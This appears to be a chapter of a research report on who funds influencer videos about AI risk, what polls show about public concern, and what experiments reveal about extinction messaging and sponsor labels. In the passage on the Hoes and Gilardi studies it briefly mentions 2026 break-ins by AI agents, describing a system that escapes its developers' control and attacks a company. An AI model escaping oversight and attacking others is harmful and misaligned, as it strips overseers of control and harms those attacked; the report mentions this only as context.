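A tutorial on a coding assistant needn't mention AI risk, so if product deals distort coverage of risk, they probably do it by discouraging creators from making certain other videos. A presenter who hopes to renew a $500,000 contract has a reason to avoid covering the sponsor's failures. Viewers wouldn't notice, because creators disclose sponsors only in the videos they make. The accounts of CNBC's report contain no example of this, so it remains a suspicion.

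### Build American AI

In 2026 WIRED reported on a campaign, paid for by Build American AI, to promote American AI through social media influencers. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but can't give them to candidates). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI's purpose as issue advertising for the industry's legislative agenda, which favours federal rules over state ones.

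Like ControlAI's American arm, Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) and can keep its donors secret. It had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026, when it was preparing a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

More is known about who funds Leading the Future. CHIP's *Propaganda dostała filtr beauty. Influencerzy straszą Chinami za pieniądze branży AI* (2026), a Polish account of WIRED's report, names OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as funders. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to either group and had given them no money or other support. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account, reports that Palantir also denied funding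 them.

These denials are consistent with the list of donors, because an executive can give his own money. Leading the Future is often described as "backed by OpenAI", but given the denials, it is safer to say that OpenAI's president backs it.

In the first of the campaign's two phases, lifestyle influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that the country must invest in American technology to keep leading in innovation and jobs. WIRED found that the post carried an advertising label but didn't name the advertiser. When The Insider looked later, someone had added a line about being proud to work with Build American AI.

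The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video, and the newsletter *The Influence Machine* says that one agency, SM4, wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences. The offer came with sample scripts, including one in which the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. She says that if China succeeds, it could get her data and her children's, and take jobs that belong in America. The script ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

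A mother who read this script out would be presenting a lobby group's text as her own discovery. The argument is also poor, because China doesn't get an American family's data by building a better model, although it might if the family used a Chinese app, and American AI can also take American jobs. The script uses two familiar AI risks, loss of privacy and loss of jobs, as reasons to support the American AI industry.

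WIRED's information came from an SM4 employee and several creators who had received offers. Their accounts are good evidence of what the agency proposed, but not of how many creators accepted or read the scripts word for word. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some creators declined because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle posts into political messages.

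People who favour rapid American development of AI point out that competition with China is real. That is a fair reason for a group to argue its case openly, but it doesn't explain why viewers were left to work out who was making it. A viewer who saw only the label "ad" on a video about family life could easily assume the sponsor was selling a kitchen gadget or a phone app, and so not think to discount the political message.

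### Urban Legend's tracked links

Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic on 16 November 2026, describes a larger and less transparent operation. Dowdell found more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely been paid" to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. He linked them to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers, and counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

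Dowdell started from the shortened links in these posts. Clicking one usually took the reader through a site called mycreator.studio before the article. The address there contained one code for the influencer and another for the campaign, so whoever ran the site could count the clicks each influencer brought in. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links, most of them on subjects other than AI.

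He had several reasons to connect the site with Urban Legend. Many of the links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and none listed only a different source. WIRED had traced another domain to the firm in 2022, and links from that domain had also passed through mycreator.studio. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the tracked links posted an invitation to become a "paid influencer", with a referral link to Urban Legend's website.

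The evidence weakens as it moves from the links to the money:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The posts used the same tracking site | Anyone can follow the links | Direct |
| Urban Legend ran the tracking | Matching tags and older links | Strong |
| Influencers earned money from the posts | Urban Legend's terms from 2023 and one influencer's invitation | Likely, but no payment records |
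| A particular company or group paid for a campaign | One labelled post names Build American AI; other ties are indirect | Weak for most campaigns |

Under the 2023 terms, Urban Legend paid for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups, so an influencer whose link nobody clicked might have earned nothing. Akshyae Singh's proposal to pay for AI safety videos by view count has a similar incentive.

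Several campaigns promoted the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China, its letter on freely available models and an interview with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But the investigators found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was involved, according to TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump.

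Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic. TechRadar says that Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond to requests for comment. Their silence doesn't show whether the reporting is accurate.

Urban Legend also seems to have sold these campaigns to several clients who disagree with each other. Many of the campaigns attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", which would be an odd message for a group close to OpenAI's president to pay for. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or supported safety measures.

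Some coverage lost these distinctions. TechRadar's headline and that of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, present the payments as fact, although Dowdell had written "likely". TechRadar also says that more than 80 influencers promoted chip exports, but that number covers all the AI campaigns, only some of which were about chips.

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, the AI safety watchdog that is working with one of the Frame fellows. The Midas Project therefore has an interest in exposing its opponents' methods, just as ControlAI's critics have an interest in exposing ControlAI's. It published its data, so others can check the links themselves, and it reported the three cautious articles, which it could have left out. Its inference about who ultimately paid deserves more caution than its account of the links.

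### News publishers' content deals

AI companies also pay news publishers for permission to use their articles. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that it was expanding a marketplace where publishers can license premium content for use in AI products (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace*, 2026).

Selling articles under such a scheme is different from selling favourable coverage. But the publisher comes to depend on income from companies its reporters cover, and an editor may worry about a contract due for renewal.

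Condé Nast, which owns WIRED, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI, and WIRED still investigated a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president. This suggests that such deals don't always prevent critical coverage, but one article can't rule out subtler effects, such as stories that nobody commissions. A proper test would compare how often publishers criticised a company before and after signing with it, and track publishers without a deal over the same period. Otherwise, a rise in criticism after a scandal could hide the effect of the contract.

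### Comparing the two kinds of payer

The table lists these payments alongside those from AI safety groups. Sabine Hossenfelder didn't identify the sponsor that wanted her to use sentences it had written, so the table leaves it out.

| Payer | Interest | Known sums | Control over the script | Disclosure | Type of channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Acceptance of its cars | Unknown | Unknown; supplied cars and staff | Named as sponsor | Educational |
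| Microsoft and Google | Users for their AI products | $400,000 to $600,000 per partnership, from one unnamed source | Unknown | Not reported | Mixed social media |
| Build American AI | Federal rules that suit the industry | $5,000 per video offered | Sample scripts | Often "ad" without the funder | Lifestyle |
| Urban Legend's clients | Varied, mostly pro-industry on AI | Unknown; payment per click or sign-up | Unknown | Mostly none | Political accounts |
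| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Unknown | Founder co-wrote one script | Named in that video, but not as co-writer | Educational and others |
| Future of Life Institute | Public concern about AI risk | $100,000 a month planned | Sets priorities for subjects; no script approval in its terms | Required, in a form the creator chooses | Creators interested in AI risk |
| Open Philanthropy | Reducing severe AI risk | $2.785 million to Rational Animations | None on one Kurzgesagt video, according to the channel | On Kurzgesagt's source page | Educational |

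The sums are hard to compare because some are for a single video and others are for years of work. Build American AI's $50 million in cash could buy 10,000 videos at $5,000 each, though the group also spends on conventional advertising. The $2.785 million for Rational Animations would buy 557. The industry's groups could easily outspend the safety groups on educational channels.

AI companies and their political groups seem so far to have preferred channels that aren't educational. Of the four industry cases in the table, only Waymo's clearly involves an educational channel, and that video is about road safety and doesn't mention extinction. ControlAI and Open Philanthropy have both paid channels that present themselves as educational for videos about the most severe AI risks. On present evidence, viewers worried that sponsors influence what science channels say about extinction have more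 reason to look at the safety groups than at the industry.

That count could change quickly, because CNBC's source described the largest product deals without naming the creators, some of whom may run educational channels. ControlAI's partners also announce its sponsorships, so reporters have found them more easily than unlabeled payments. As a result, payers that disclose their role will look more active than those that hide it.

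The industry's political campaigns have the worse record on disclosure. A viewer of the Rational Animations video could find out that ControlAI was involved and look up what it wanted, but someone who saw Strahle's post on the day it appeared could not do the same for Build American AI. The two groups differ less in their influence over scripts. Build American AI offered creators sentences to say, and ControlAI's founder helped write a full narration. An objection to one of these practices on grounds of editorial control also applies to the other, regardless of the message.

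## What viewing figures and opinion surveys show about audiences

YouTube channels can see how long people watched a video and where they stopped, but not whether anyone understood or believed it. Opinion surveys measure beliefs, and surveys in 2026 found that most Americans were uneasy about AI and that extinction ranked low among their worries. It is much harder to tell whether videos caused any of that unease.

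### What a channel can measure

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, started a video programme in 2025. Its first long video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The team said in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it wanted the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. The next video was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

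Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, published unusually full figures for both.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

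The team had expected the AI 2027 video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. Staff time accounts for over two-thirds of the video's cost, so the figure of $0.11 per hour of viewing depends heavily on how one values 450 hours of work. Without staff time, it falls to less than four cents.

The value of that hour is far less certain. Messinger guessed that it is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Enough viewing to match one hour of reading would therefore cost between $0.33 and $33. She thought even the low estimate of value compared well with the group's other programmes, but wrote that the team lacked good data on who was watching and whether watching changed their behaviour. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but hadn't decided how, which makes a change in behaviour hard to measure.

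YouTube's own tools don't show whether a video leaves viewers better informed. Google's *Measure key moments for audience retention* describes a graph of how many people are watching at each moment, which a channel can split by new and returning viewers or by subscribers and non-subscribers. A spike may mean that people replayed a passage because it was very good or because it was unclear. Channels can also test several titles and thumbnails against each other, which Messinger called crucial, but such a test only shows which version attracts more viewers.

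Even a channel with all its own data can struggle to answer simple questions about cause. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would recommend it more. Messinger could see no clear effect on the video's views, though she suspected that Green's request had brought in subscribers.

### How many viewers reached the doubts

The AI 2027 video is about 34 minutes long, so the average view lasted

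0.29 × 34 ≈ 9.9 minutes.

That point falls during "China Wakes Up", while the story is still building, according to the chapter times in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. The presenter discusses how believable the story is in "Zooming Out", which starts at 26:30.

The average alone doesn't show how many people got that far. If everyone left after ten minutes, nobody did. If 29% watched to the end and the rest left at once, 29% did. The largest possible share comes from supposing that some viewers left just as the doubts began and everyone else left immediately:

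9.9 ÷ 26.5 ≈ 37%.

If people watched from the start without skipping, at least 63% of the views, or about 5.6 million, ended before "Zooming Out". The true number is probably higher, because viewers leave throughout a video. The retention graph would give the exact share.

When a channel tells an alarming story first and qualifies it afterwards, even a careful and complete caveat at 26:30 can come after most viewers have stopped watching. These viewers are unlikely to be a random sample. Some will have left because they already found the story implausible, so they needed the caveat least.

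Comments can't replace a survey of viewers, because they leave out people who didn't write one, such as those who felt only mildly worried. The AI 2027 video received 35,000 comments, about one for every 250 views. Some commenters praised the production, while others complained of fearmongering or speculation.

### Trust in news

Young people increasingly get their news from the kinds of places where these videos appear. According to Craig (2026), a newsletter writer summarising the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, most people under 25 get their news from social media, video or a chatbot rather than from a publisher, and only 37% of people trust the news. The report is based on almost 100,000 interviews.

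The 37% does not measure trust in science channels. Someone who distrusts newspapers may trust Kurzgesagt completely, and may have turned to it because of that distrust. To measure trust in science channels, pollsters would have to ask about them by name. They could then reveal a particular video's funder to half the respondents and see whether their trust in the video fell.

### Agreeing that AI is dangerous and caring about it

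Pollsters can ask people an open question about what worries them or have them rate each danger on a list. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), a Rethink Priorities report on an online survey of about 1,500 adults in Great Britain, notes that the better method depends on what one wants to know. Open questions show what is already on people's minds, while ratings show what people think once a subject has been raised and so tend to make a neglected danger look more prominent than it is.

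In a 2023 online poll of American adults, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. When the research group that ran the poll asked Americans in another survey for the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The answers are compatible, since people can support work on a danger without thinking it the greatest one. But a video that quotes only the 59% figure will make the public seem far more preoccupied with AI than it was.

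The polling firm Civiqs surveyed over 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025 for *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. The last might include fear of a takeover, but extinction was not among the main reasons.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, also found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI, after job losses and harm to human relationships. It gave this ranking to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which doesn't report the question asked. The foundation's large survey, which it announced in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), covered about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *Survey reveals chasm between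 public and expert views of AI* reports that respondents expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, the area where many safety researchers fear it could help someone make a weapon.

Seismic wants people to take civic action on AI, so it has a reason to look for the messages that work best. Its ranking could still be right, and it counts against the approach of groups that lead with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. However, people who believe a message may still not act on it if they think nothing they do will help.

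An Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults for ABC News and The Washington Post found much the same order of dangers. It ran from 9 to 13 October 2026, after a month of warnings from AI researchers and executives. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54% that inequality would grow. The lowest share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

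Respondents were judging the size of each risk, so extinction's last place on this list doesn't mean they care about it least. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might reasonably decline to call that risk "high" and still consider it the most important item.

Small changes in wording can move the figure a long way. These three American polls all concern human survival.

| What people were asked about | Result | Pollster and date |
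|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 43% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
| Whether AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% very or somewhat likely | David Shor, autumn 2026 |
| Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk | Ipsos, October 2026 |

The 64% comes from Shor, a pollster whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. It is nearly double the Ipsos figure, although the polls were probably only weeks apart. Shor asked voters and Ipsos asked all adults, but the wording probably explains more of the gap. Voters could agree with Shor's question if they thought it only somewhat likely that AI *could* pose a threat, so a headline saying that most voters expect AI to threaten humanity would overstate the result. Neither figure measures respondents' p(doom).

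Shor also found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Mowshowitz, who wants the public to worry more, conceded that the issue remained a low priority for voters.

In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). People may rank AI higher when asked to look ahead than when deciding how to vote. "AI development" also covers jobs, among other issues, so the result doesn't show how many people worry about extinction.

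### Whether people want AI to slow down

Support for slowing AI was broad among Americans in late 2026. Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of them thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, with the rest unsure or not answering. A CBS News poll, published on 18 September in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

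Support looks higher when the question offers a more attractive choice. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement. Few people will say they oppose being careful, so the 55% figure is the better guide to support for an actual slowdown.

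The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly was almost the same before and after the events of September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts it at 63% of adults between 17 and 23 February. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% in the run-up to the November midterm elections.

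The apparent lack of change may be misleading, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the AP-NORC answers leave almost no room for unsure people. Among Pew respondents who had a view, 75% (63 ÷ 84) thought AI was advancing too quickly. By that measure opinion may have softened, though nobody knows how the unsure people would have answered if pressed. In between, an Economist/YouGov poll found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Differences between pollsters can easily be larger than any real change over those months.

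Trends are more reliable when one pollster repeats the same question, but small changes can still be sampling error. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest since March. With about 1,277 people in each poll, two samples can differ by nearly four points by chance.

### Why rising concern doesn't show that the videos worked

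In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. AI safety groups paid for many videos in the second of those years. The videos may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

The most popular video on 80,000 Hours' channel, about AI 2027, came out too late to explain the rise in concern that YouGov measured. The share of people concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and the video came out on 9 July (Floyd, 2025, *We're not ready for superintelligence*). Its audience was also too small to cause a rise of that size by itself. Six points is about 16 million American adults. Even if each of the video's 8.9 million views had come from a different American adult who became concerned for the first time, the figure would have risen by only a little over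 three points. Many videos together could have a larger effect, as could viewers who talked to their friends.

By September 2026, public concern about AI had many possible causes besides videos, including the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation and executives' calls for a slowdown. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about those calls, a far larger audience than any single video's. People were also arguing about data centres before an election, worrying about their jobs and using AI more. Video makers were responding to the same events, so views and concern could have risen together even if no video persuaded anyone.

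Worry about AI can also lead people to watch videos about it, because worried people look for such videos and YouTube recommends them to people who are likely to watch. Messinger noticed that people became more likely to click on the AI 2027 video as YouTube showed it to a wider audience. A poll showing that viewers are more worried than non-viewers would therefore be weak evidence that the videos caused the worry. Age differences are also hard to interpret. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Young people watch more online video, but they also have more of their working lives ahead of them, and either could explain the gap.

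Repeating identical questions helps to date a change in opinion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, so another round would be fairly comparable with the months before the September surge. Daily tracking like Civiqs's could show whether opinion moved before or after a particular video. But even a daily series can't separate the effects of a resignation, an executive's essay and a dozen videos that all appear in the same fortnight.

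Polls of this size are also too small to detect what one video does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups on a question that splits people about evenly, a pollster needs roughly

n = 3.92 ÷ d²

people in each group. Suppose a video persuades 10% of its viewers, which would be a remarkable success, and 3% of adults watch it. National opinion then moves by 0.3 points, and detecting that would take about 436,000 people before the video and as many again after it. If researchers instead choose at random who watches the video and who watches something unrelated, the difference between the groups is 10 points, and about 400 people in each are enough. Random assignment also deals with the rival causes, because both groups live through the same news. Political scientists at the University of Zurich have already used it to test headlines about AI risk on more than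 10,000 people, according to Neuroscience News.

People who watch a video for a study may pay more attention than they would at home, so a channel would also want a test under ordinary conditions. 80,000 Hours could run one with its newsletter, which has over 500,000 subscribers. It could send the video link to a random half of them a few weeks before the other half and survey both groups in between. If one in five of the early half watched and the video persuaded one in ten of those, the groups would differ by two percentage points, and detecting that difference would take about 9,800 replies from each group. The subscribers already know 80,000 Hours, so the result might not hold for strangers who find the video on YouTube.

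## Experiments on risk messages, sponsor labels and stated uncertainty

Randomised experiments with AI headlines suggest that extinction warnings make people take extinction a little more seriously without reliably lowering their concern about present harms. In experiments on other subjects, giving a range around a figure reduced trust in communicators only slightly, while vaguely admitting doubt reduced it more.

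### The distraction argument

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though the Lords accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

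The distraction argument depends on a chain of causes. Stories about extinction must draw attention to extinction. That attention must come at the expense of present AI harms rather than unrelated topics. The neglected harms must then get weaker remedies than they otherwise would.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the premises of the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attention might have grown more without that talk. If articles about biased algorithms rose from 100 a year to 150, for example, they might otherwise have risen to 200. Ruling this out requires a comparison group.

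### Five headlines and three ratings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present problems such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

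Participants then rated statements about what AI might do, using up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely they thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The 3,000 Americans in Study 1 rated only capability. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In Study 3 they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

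The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because testing dozens of hypotheses will produce some low p-values by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
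| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a modest effect. Six of the seven ratings for present harms also rose, mostly by amounts that chance could explain, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

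The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3 was larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one each, so it deserves more weight. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, which gives a 95% interval of

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40.

Study 3 is therefore compatible with a small drop in the perceived impact of present harms, but not with one as large as Study 2 found. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair and more cautious than their paper's title.

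Participants in Study 3 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even in the group that had just read about extinction. But they gave both about the same score for impact. Taken literally, the impact scores would mean that the end of humanity matters about as much as a rise in misinformation. Perhaps people gave a high score to anything serious, in which case the impact scale is not a sensitive measure of whether reading about extinction distracts people from present harms.

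### Limited space in newsrooms and parliaments

In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualification "automatically" is useful because a survey participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but an editor with room for one AI story has to choose between them.

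Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 20 hearings on AI a year, all about present harms. If it gives five of them to extinction, only 15 remain for present harms, even though its members are no less worried about those harms. But if extinction warnings persuade the committee to hold 30 hearings, and it gives five to extinction, present harms get 25. The outcome depends on whether the warnings increase the total attention that AI gets, which a survey of individual readers can't show.

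*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes the same reservation and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the matters Hoes and Gilardi leave open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A closer test would randomly assign briefings to working editors or parliamentary staff and ask them to fill ten slots with stories or hearings. Counts of news articles up to October 2024 show little sign that documented harms are being crowded out.

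The participants also read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from watching a channel such as Species every week. The studies predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. A system that escapes its developers' control and attacks a company is both a present harm and a possible warning of something worse, so AI risks have become harder to sort into the two categories that Hoes and Gilardi compared.

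### Longer warnings, talks and videos

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned each a packet of articles. Four packets explained AI in neutral terms. The "Doomsday" packet contained excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test.

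The 97 remaining readers of the Doomsday packet became less positive about AI's effect on society and somewhat less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The factors were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Views on whether AI would replace human workers probably didn't change. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising after a packet about catastrophe.

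The researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so random assignment doesn't strengthen these results. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, in a fixed order, and some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the new questions. Comparing the Doomsday readers with people who had read a neutral packet would address this, and Hou and colleagues have published the data needed for that comparison.

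Their main experiment tested the effect of describing software as if it were a person, a habit critics often complain about in presenters. One neutral packet said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little difference across the 718 people who read the neutral packets. When the researchers pooled the packets, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was unclear on the other. Words like "think" may do less immediate damage than critics suppose, although these edits were far milder than the Species title about attempted murder.

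*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift among 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, though people who already knew the subject well moved less. They were asked to assume that AI development would go ahead unimpeded, so the 70% is not their overall estimate of the risk. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an evening hearing about the danger and knew what the organisers were measuring.

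*Paper Summary*, a write-up of research on communicating AI risk to Americans and Dutch people, describes an older set of ten surveys, each with 50 participants, on several media items, including videos. On average, participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next century at 13.5% before seeing an item and 20.3% afterwards. The researchers also counted how many people the items had affected, but for this question they counted a fall in someone's percentage as no change. If answers varied at random, with a third rising, a third falling and a third staying the same, one person in three would still be counted as having become more aware of the risk. The average is a safer measure because falls cancel out rises.

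The videos seemed to do better than the other items in those surveys, but the items also differed in content. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, though its subject was international relations. The researchers presented material as an AI-generated video, a long text with images, a plain long text or a short text, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. AI-generated footage is a poor proxy for a Kurzgesagt animation, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a video on AI risk will move people more than an article.

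Specialists are harder to study because there are fewer of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, who read randomly assigned material about AI safety. They became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show whether the readings caused it. Even with the experts split into just two groups, a study of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more.

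The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which existential risk came last, measured how compelling messages were relative to each other. Each respondent saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times. This produces a clear ranking, but some theme has to come last even if people find all of them persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

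The paper, written by people who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argues that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss warnings of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a strong version of this claim, since their participants on average moved towards the warning. The two results are compatible if people can believe that AI might be able to destroy humanity and still find concern about their jobs a better reason to contact a politician.

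### Sponsor labels

None of these experiments varied what people were told about who paid for the message, so they can't show whether disclosure works. Experiments on ordinary advertising would be only a partial guide, because viewers already know what a phone maker wants from them, while many will never have heard of ControlAI or Build American AI.

To be of use, a label has to be noticed, and the viewer has to understand what the payer wants and judge the video differently as a result. Suppose half of viewers notice a label, 40% of those understand the payer's aim, and half of those adjust their judgement. The label has then affected

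0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

of the audience. These figures are invented, but they show how a label could satisfy a disclosure rule and leave nine viewers in ten exactly where they were.

A fall in trust alone wouldn't show that a sponsor label had helped. In the video that ControlAI's founder helped write, the narrator accurately reports that the Statement on AI Risk exists, then overstates what its signatories expected. A good label would make viewers more sceptical of the second claim than of the first. If viewers became equally sceptical of both, they would have learned to distrust the sponsor without getting better at spotting its errors. Some viewers might trust the video more, because a channel that names its sponsor seems honest.

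Researchers could test this by randomly assigning viewers to one of four versions of that video:

- no label
- the word "ad"
- "Paid for by ControlAI"
- "Paid for by ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and whose founder helped write the script"

Afterwards they would ask viewers who had paid, what the funder wanted and how far they believed each claim. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether naming the funder matters, and the fourth would show whether people need to know the funder's aims and its role in the script. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,570 people in each group (3.92 ÷ 0.05²), or about 6,300 in all. Repeating the test with Veritasium's Waymo-sponsored video would show whether audiences discount claims more when a company funds them than when a campaign group does.

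### A range costs less trust than vague words

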